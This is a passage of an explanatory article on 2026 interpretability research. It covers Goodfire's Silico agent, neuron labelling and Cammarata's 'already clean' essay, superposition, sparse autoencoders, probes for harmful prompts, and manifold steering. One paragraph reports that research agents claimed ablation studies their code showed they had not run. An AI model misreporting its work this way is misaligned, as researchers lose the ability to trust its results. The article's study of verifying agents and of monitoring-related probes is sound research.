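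In 2026 Goodfire turned its internal tools into a product called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that "plans and runs experiments, returns results, and learns over time". Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam. This covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each, not including the work of checking the results. Enterprise customers pay that price for each user, and The Cognitive Revolution compares it with research projects by Goodfire's own staff, which can cost millions. Goodfire also plans grants for AI safety researchers.

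Balsam wants customers to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students, though one person would struggle to read that much work. He says that Silico's advantages over a general coding agent include software for very large models and research judgement that Goodfire's staff have written into its instructions. His examples of outside use include Cameron Berg's work on introspection, which found that models apparently couldn't detect whether someone had inserted a concept into their activations, but could accurately identify the concept. Another user repaired a failed training run by editing weights. These examples are encouraging, but the company selling Silico chose them, and they don't show how often its experiments go wrong.

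### What outsiders have found about agents

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses agents to find and explain features in the Gemma 2 models. One agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, tests them on prompts written for the purpose, and then revises them.

*Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a report on the forum LessWrong, first checked explanations that simpler software had written for 50 Gemma 2 features. It found that 38% failed because they were too broad, too narrow or wrong. The researchers then built an agent that could test its ideas and steer the model. In a direct comparison, the agent only matched Delphi's scores, and human experts scored below both. The experts may have been worse at the task, or the scoring may reward the wrong things, in which case the tie with Delphi doesn't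 mean much.

In a more worrying example from the FAR.AI talk, agents claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker's group built MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks whether another agent followed its plan, reruns its experiments and tests whether its findings extend to new cases. But MechEvalAgent can also make things up, and *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating it. For now, a team that relies on agents should at least rerun the decisive experiment itself.

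### Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

Cheaper recording and agents that can work nonstop don't help outsiders who lack access to a model's weights. Silico's agents, for example, run on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its customers can use them to look inside only models whose weights they have. Independent researchers have to study open models and hope that the strongest closed ones work similarly.

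The methods carry over between open and closed models. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on both, and steering works on both. It is less clear whether two models compute an answer in the same way. McDougall and colleagues repeated an Anthropic comparison on Gemma 3 1B and, like Anthropic, found that cross-layer transcoders gave simpler diagrams of a computation than single-layer ones. The replication is useful, but it concerns the tools more than the models, and it tested a closed-model result on an open model, not the reverse. The paper does not show whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers by the method that Anthropic found in its own model.

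Balsam argues that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. He says Goodfire has used open models as large as Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, to repeat its work on predicting what a model will learn from a dataset. If so, that is good evidence that interpretability works on more than toy models, but it isn't evidence about Claude or GPT. He also says that practically every language model arranges emotions in a circle, by how pleasant and how intense they are. Goodfire can presumably check this itself only in models whose weights it has.

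Outsiders need tests of whether findings on open models hold on leading closed ones, but published examples are hard to find. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could run these tests without releasing any weights, by repeating well-known open-model experiments on their own systems and publishing both the failures and the successes. Outsiders would still have to trust each company's reported results, unless it let them submit their own code to run on the model.

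## Reading single neurons

Neurons are the easiest part of a model's recorded activations to examine. Researchers don't have to train another network to find them, and each neuron has only one number to follow. For several years, though, most researchers thought that the neurons of language models were too muddled to read one at a time. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish this belief, argued that it was largely wrong.

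### Labelling a neuron

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and picks out the passages where the neuron was most active. A person or a language model reads them and proposes a description, such as "words for boats". To test it, a second language model sees only the description and some fresh text, and guesses how active the neuron is on each token. A common score is the correlation between the guesses and the recorded activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the description is no help. Here is an invented example:

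| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 | |
| Guess from "words for boats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Guess from "boats and places where they dock" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.99 |

Adding the docks to the description raises its score because this neuron also responds to "harbour". A real test uses many passages, including some where the neuron is inactive, because otherwise a description that is far too broad could score well. Tools such as Delphi automate all of this.

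In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the team's most generous measure.

Labels made this way can mislead because the passages that excite a neuron most may not be typical of the text it responds to. A neuron might respond strongly to boats and weakly to legal terms, but the weak response may affect the model more often if legal terms are common in the text. Other neurons are easier to describe by their effect than by what excites them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found two neurons in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta,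 that make the word "fraction" less likely. In one prompt, ablating the pair raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. A list of the passages that excite these neurons might not reveal that effect.

### Three features in two neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that the neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and that nobody could see what these had in common.

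In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* set out an influential explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features by overlapping them but sometimes confuses them as a result. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress invented features into a small number of neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were rare enough, the networks learned to overlap them.

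The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads each feature as a probe does, by multiplying and adding with the feature's arrow. When two features' arrows are 120 degrees apart, each feature produces a reading of −0.5 for the other. The network then sets every negative reading to zero.

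| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it identifies the right pair but outputs each at half strength, and when all three are present, it outputs zero for each. This arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and did not represent C would be wrong on the 1% of inputs that contain C, over 30 times as often. If each feature were present half the time, both networks would be wrong on half of all inputs,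 so overlapping would have no advantage.

Packing in more features makes the confusion worse. *God Help Us* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". If the five arrows are evenly spaced and apple lies between dog and heart, activating dog and heart together gives a reading of 0.62 for apple but only 0.19 each for dog and heart.

A single neuron in the three-feature network is hard to interpret. The first neuron, for example, rises for A and falls for both B and C. Researchers thought they were seeing roughly this in real models, so many turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which look for the arrows instead. But the tiny networks show only that superposition can happen, and a neuron can also look polysemantic without it. For example, two features could lie along the diagonals of two neurons, so that each neuron responds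 to both features even though the features don't interfere.

The observer may also have misunderstood what the neuron represents. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggested that models may use concepts that people don't recognise. The commenter imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics trying to interpret a part of a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The inputs that activate it most strongly might look like an arbitrary mixture to that researcher.

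### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata makes a similar argument in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. When he looked again at the images that activate it and asked what single thing they might show, he saw a V shape within seconds. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes reduce its activity.

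He calls the more general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires new meanings related to its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might take it for a random mixture. Recursive generalization differs from superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur at the same time.

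Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *I Can See Everything* quotes several other examples from the essay. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently meaningless characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. Another neuron responds to the satisfaction of discovering that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons like this, for feelings and social cues, are among the most common.

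He also went back to GPT-2 XL, used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons, and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Neurons in many newer models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so each has a positive and a negative end, or "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He says models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

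Cammarata concludes from this that researchers can study a network's own mechanisms without first untangling them, and that the work should get easier over time, because each neuron they understand helps to explain its neighbours. He also expects larger models to be easier to study, since their neurons have narrower functions. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, though, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he separates what he observed from his explanations and his more speculative hopes.

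### From 1.7% to 90%

It is tempting to read the percentages as progress from 1.7% to 70% to 90%, but they measure different things.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL describe the same network, and a sample of 500 random neurons should give the true share to within about four percentage points. The main problem in comparing the figures is that the 2023 project and the new study used different standards. A description can capture a neuron's one main meaning and still predict its activations poorly, for instance if the neuron is often weakly active for other reasons. The labelling tools have also become much better, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from an easier standard. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 measure would help to separate the two effects.

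The Qwen3-32B figure comes from a different model and also counts something different. A neuron that responds to boats at its positive end and to legal terms at its negative end has two clean poles, but someone labelling the whole neuron would call it polysemantic. One "main job" may also include small offshoots, and the percentages depend on the auditors' thresholds. Mowshowitz, who admires the work, says nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

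Goodfire promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments. This seems to be *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, which Curt Tigges, Cammarata and three colleagues released in November. Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, cite it as evidence that another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, computes with small numbers of neurons, and that short descriptions can predict when its neurons are strongly active. Predicting strong activity is a useful test of a description, but it doesn't show what the weaker activations do.

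### The objections

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a group of meanings, which occur together because they are similar to the network. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. That seems right, but it brings him closer to his critics, because a safety team can't tell from this neuron alone whether the model has detected a cat, whatever the reason for the mixture.

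There is also a risk of explaining too much, because a clever person or a language model can find something in common between almost any two things. The V shape is convincing because it predicts responses to pictures that nobody used in coming up with it, such as the pool table. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is weaker evidence of a single meaning, since it depends on the neuron's history. Researchers could check that history in copies of the model saved during training. They could also test whether meanings that share a neuron are more alike than meanings paired at random, as Cammarata's account predicts and superposition does not.

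Nanda also worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does may not be able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active along with one for socks. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a related doubt about whether a large enough catalogue of features, each with its own meaning, would completely describe a model. Cammarata answers that the neurons around each one limit what it could be doing, so a whole network may be easier to understand than one part of it. The hope that this will be most of what researchers need is still highly speculative, as he acknowledges.

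A post that Mowshowitz reproduces lists Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, among the specialists who thought the essay was merely "fine", while people at OpenAI who work on other things were calling it historic. Gao had defended ambitious interpretability, so he might have been expected to welcome the essay more warmly than Nanda. But his complaint about the field had been that its explanations of circuits were incomplete, and labels for single neurons don't fix that.

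### Small groups of neurons

Some of the best evidence that neurons are useful units came from outside Goodfire, months before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit research lab Transluce asked how many neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement (Arora, Wu et al., 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like", and "The athlete that the manager", which should continue with "likes". They then looked for the smallest set of parts that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when they fixed the other parts at their average activations.

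Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured an MLP's combined output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's own activation instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons, counted once for each token where they mattered, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. In a separate task like the Dallas example, the team found small sets of neurons that represented the step from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

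This shows why a small unexplained share of neurons could matter, though it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. If 3% of neurons were not understood and they were spread evenly, a circuit of 200 would contain about six, and nobody would know in advance whether those six mattered.

Researchers often train transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a larger dictionary of features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the learned features are close copies of single neurons already in the model. For a typical feature of this kind, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature would be active with a score of at least 97.7%, where guessing scores 50%.

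*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks subject-verb agreement through the training of the Pythia models, small open models with many saved copies. It counts how many neurons account for half of a model's control over agreement, and concludes that the number falls as training continues. In the model with a billion parameters, the number fell from 42 to 21 between two early copies but was back at 41 in a later one. The later group still included 20 of the 21 neurons.

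All these projects began with a chosen task or tool. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, estimated which neurons mattered most to each prediction, and grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested each group on new prompts, both by removing it and by removing almost everything else in the same layers.

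After the word "an", one group of six neurons in six layers raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model gave its most likely next word an average probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42. When the researchers instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are important for a large share of all prompts, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

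The six neurons partly duplicate one another. With the rest of their layers removed, taking out any one of the six made almost no difference, but taking out several did. So a neuron's label may be correct even if the model behaves the same after a researcher ablates that neuron. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, depended heavily on a single neuron.

The method found thousands of groups, but they account for little of the model's behaviour so far, even though most of its neurons have readable labels. On 10.3% of new prompts, some group explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. A single group explained at least 12 of the 32 layers on only 3.3% of prompts. When a language model sorted a selection of the groups by function, 42.3% dealt with common phrases and only 3.7% with retrieving facts or computing something. The search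 covers only the last token of each prompt and favours frequent behaviours, so it may miss a great deal, and the true share of prompts that groups can explain could be higher than 10.3%.

Neurons are also only part of the model. Attention heads don't contain any, and the residual stream has far fewer entries than there are neurons writing to it. Even if every neuron had one clear job, their outputs would probably have to overlap in the stream, much like the three features in two neurons. Goodfire's Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects no single tool to be enough. He considers the MLPs fairly tractable already but thinks the residual stream and attention will each need a different method.

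## Finding concepts as directions and as curved surfaces

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons to label. SAEs were the field's main tool for several years, and Goodfire used them in 2024 to read and steer Llama 3 8B. By 2026 Goodfire's researchers were arguing that many concepts form curves and surfaces, which no single direction can represent.

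### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each entry in a dictionary. Each entry also has an arrow of length 1, and the decoder multiplies every arrow by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the activation. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, then

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so an entry is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The columns of the matrix D are the arrows. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible:

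loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second part is the sparsity penalty, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the penalty is lower for those that use few entries, with small strengths.

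Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, which a researcher has labelled "Texas", "food" and "barbecue". A passage about a barbecue restaurant in Austin gives the activation (6, 9).

| Entry | Arrow | Encoder's calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 6 − 9 = −3 | 0 |
| Food | (0, 1) | 9 − 6 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Barbecue | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6×6 + 0.8×9 − 0.8 = 10 | 10 |

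With c at zero, the decoder returns 0.5×(0, 1) + 10×(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8.5). The second number is too low by 0.5, so the reconstruction error is 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05 and the loss is 1.30. The SAE could instead have used "Texas" at 6 and "food" at 9, which would reconstruct the activation exactly. But the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 1.5, so training favours the less accurate description.

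The penalty also makes every strength a little too low. If a single entry should have strength 10 and the SAE gives it strength z, the loss is (10 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z is 10 − λ/2. This bias is one of several problems that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute to the penalty in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Many newer designs avoid the bias by replacing the penalty with a limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

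### What a team has to choose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical setup in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model with 26 layers. The dictionary had 73,728 entries, 32 times the number of dimensions in the stream, and between 80 and 320 could be active at once. Training on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one GPU.

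A larger dictionary can include rarer concepts, but it takes more compute to train and leaves more entries for somebody to label. Each entry needs its own row in the encoder and arrow in the decoder, about 340 million numbers in total in this case. Allowing more entries to be active improves the reconstruction but makes each activation harder to read, because a person has to make sense of 320 labels instead of 80.

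An SAE describes only the layer it was trained on, so the choice of layer matters. Covering all 26 layers at five levels of sparsity would take 130 SAEs and about 1,560 GPU-hours, or about $4,700 at $3 an hour. A company could afford that, but one full set of dictionaries would contain 1.9 million entries to label.

The concepts an SAE can learn depend on the text it is trained on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that their SAEs for a chat model detected harmful requests better when the training text included real conversations as well as general text. Retraining from scratch on conversations did no better than briefly fine-tuning an existing SAE on them, so the team recommends fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

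### How dictionaries fail

A concept that has one entry in a small dictionary may be split into several in a larger one. For example, a single entry for days of the week may become a separate entry for each day. Researchers can see this by training dictionaries of two sizes on the same activations and checking which entries are active on the same text. Both descriptions may be correct, but the number of concepts a researcher finds depends partly on the dictionary size she picked.

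Absorption is more troublesome. In the barbecue example, the passage was about Texas, but the "Texas" entry was inactive because the more specific entry had taken over its share of the activation. The label "Texas" would look right on most passages where the entry is active, so someone would find the gaps only by collecting passages about Texas and counting how often the entry was inactive. A monitor that relied on a general entry for deception could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of nested dictionaries of several sizes trained together, made substantial progress on absorption.

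Some entries never activate. These "dead" entries contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the usable dictionary is smaller than its nominal size. They tend to stay dead because, in a basic SAE, the training procedure gets no signal about how to improve them. A team can find them by running a few million tokens through the SAE and checking which entries stay at zero, and can then restart them with new random values.

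SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always guesses the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − average x‖²)

The fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison reached about 0.85, so they missed about 15%. Smith and colleagues found evidence that some of what SAEs miss is useful information rather than noise. When they trained probes for harmful intent on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts.

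Retraining an SAE from a different random start gives a different dictionary of directions. Researchers measure the difference by pairing each direction in one dictionary with the most similar direction in the other and counting how many have no close match. If a model used one fixed set of concepts and SAEs found it, nearly every direction should have a close match.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. When all the features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of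 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to identify nearly all the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is a problem for safety work, which is often about rare behaviour. The artificial data may be harder than real activations, since random directions have none of the structure that a trained model presumably has. Still, the result shows that an SAE can score well on reconstruction while finding few of the features.

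The team then trained SAEs on real activations while restricting some of their parts to random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well people or models could label their entries, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single entries that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. One of the restrictions is milder than it sounds. Each arrow must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. The results therefore mainly show that the benchmarks barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a heavily restricted one, and are weaker evidence about whether SAEs learn anything.

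### Google DeepMind's comparison with probes

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues tested whether they were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the stream, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team hoped that a probe using only a few SAE entries would rely on the relevant concepts and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

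The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources as the unfamiliar set. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to trick a model into complying. Others came with instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The unfamiliar set used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training.

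The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the single best SAE entry could not fit its training examples. A probe on about 20 entries fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAE did help the team find one problem in the data. Its entries showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison. This may have helped the linear probe too, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

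The researchers concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and made basic research on them a lower priority. They offered two explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case the probe found a useful mixture of many concepts, or it may be a basic concept that the SAE failed to learn. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also tested a concept that the researchers could name in advance and had thousands of labelled examples of, and a probe should do best under those conditions. An SAE needs no labels, so it may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

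Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They found that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find flawed data about as well as SAEs could. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team warns that better reconstruction may not make SAEs more useful. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, so it had evidently not given up on SAEs.

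### Why one direction may not be enough

SAEs depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions and that an activation is a sum of a few of them. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that every SAE design has assumptions like these built in, which limit the concepts it can detect. An SAE may miss a concept whose shape doesn't fit its assumptions, or split it across several features.

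The days of the week are the standard example of a curved representation. Researchers had found by 2024 that language models arrange them in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. In an idealised version, the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). A probe along Monday's direction gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them, and any other single direction will also separate some of the days poorly. Two directions together locate every day exactly, but neither is a concept that a person would recognise.

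The circle also shows what can go wrong with steering. Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), so the steering vector from Monday to Friday is (−1.90, −0.43). The table shows the points reached by adding different amounts of this vector to Monday.

| Start | Amount added | Result | Distance from centre | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | half | (0.05, −0.22) | 0.22 | Saturday and Sunday, equally |
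| Monday | once | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 | Friday |
| Monday | twice | (−2.80, −0.87) | 2.93 | Friday |
| Wednesday | once | (−2.12, 0.54) | 2.19 | Thursday |

Halfway along the vector, the activation is at 22% of the radius, almost as far from the nearest days as neighbouring days are from each other. Adding the vector twice puts the activation nearly three times as far from the centre as the days are. The vector also doesn't work as "four days later", since adding it to Wednesday leads to a point beyond Thursday instead of to Sunday.

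The model's later layers learned to process activations that occur in ordinary use, all of which lie near the circle. Training didn't determine what they should do with an activation from the middle of the circle or from far outside it. This is a plausible reason why researchers who increase the strength of a steering vector often find that steering works at first, but then the model starts to repeat itself or produce nonsense. The same problem could arise if a concept lay along a straight line, because ordinary activations would cover only part of the line and strong enough steering would go beyond that part.

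Curved arrangements like this are often called manifolds, the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) lists other examples, such as a surface of colours and the tree of life in a genome model.

### Steering around the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle of days instead of across it, in an experiment reported in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and described in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations at layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer. This gave one point for each day, and they drew a smooth curve through the seven points. To steer the model,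 they replaced its activation with one from further along the curve.

As they moved from Monday to Friday this way, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some went to words that aren't days.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the team fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answers, treating each answer's list of probabilities as a point. They steered in 50 small steps between every pair of days and measured how far the outputs strayed from this second curve. They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They also checked whether distances between activations, measured both along the first curve and in a straight line, matched distances between answers.

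| Task | Match with answers, along the curve | Match, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The match scores are correlations, so 1 is a perfect match. Lower straying scores are better. On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary answers.

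Some of this advantage follows from how the method works. The curve from Monday to Friday passes through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so the model should be expected to give those answers on the way. The curve and the straight line start and end at the same points, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Friday" gains nothing from the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a better test, which works in reverse. They started from a smooth change in the model's answers and had an algorithm search for activations that would produce it, without giving it the activation curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations it found followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did, with a fit of 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.23 to 0.42. The fit for ages was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24.

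The team also tried a pattern that Llama could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 by 5 grid, then gave the model long sequences of the words visited on a random walk across the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet that preserved the grid's layout, and steering along the sheet moved the model's predictions horizontally or vertically on the grid, independently of each other.

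In all the language tasks, the researchers knew the order of the values beforehand and could read the result from the next word. Nobody knows the right order, or even the right number of dimensions, for flattery or refusal. Companies want steering mostly for concepts like these, which Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested. *Single Token Geometry 04*, a critique by an author with a rival theory, calls the work important but says it doesn't define "manifold" well enough. Goodfire's researchers partly concede this in another paper, calling the word "partly convention" and "partly hope".

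### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when someone trains an ordinary SAE on a model that represents concepts as curves. They describe three possible outcomes. In compact capture, the SAE describes the circle of days well with a few entries that are active for every day in different proportions, much as a map uses the same two coordinates for every town. In shattering, each stretch of the circle gets its own entry. Dilution lies in between, with many entries that partly overlap.

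They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Compact capture was best when about four entries could be active at once. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. These SAEs mostly diluted the curves. On a curve of years, for instance, some entries were active for years with a particular final digit, while others covered a decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve, with an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show that the model has a scale running from cold to hot.

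Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several known failures. A curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, so each training run may cut it differently. Steering with one entry pushes the activation off the curve, and a label for one piece may make little sense without the others. They see these results more as evidence that researchers have misread SAEs than that SAEs fail.

This is convincing for years and temperatures, but it doesn't easily explain Google DeepMind's result. The linear probe that beat the SAE used a single direction and detected harmful intent in Gemma almost perfectly. Even if harmful intent has a curved shape in Gemma, the SAE missed a direction that would have been good enough. Splitting, absorption or the unexplained part of the activation could each account for that without any curves.

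If the pieces of a curve are in the dictionary, researchers can try to reassemble them. Bhalla and colleagues record which entries are often active together and which rarely are. They then fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which scores each pair after allowing for how often each entry is active overall. They look for groups with strong scores, whether positive or negative, since two pieces of the same curve may never be active at once. This separated colours, days and temperatures much better than comparing the entries' directions. It also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But the method depends on how cleanly the SAE divided the curve, and the team calls it a workaround.

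### Dictionaries of blocks

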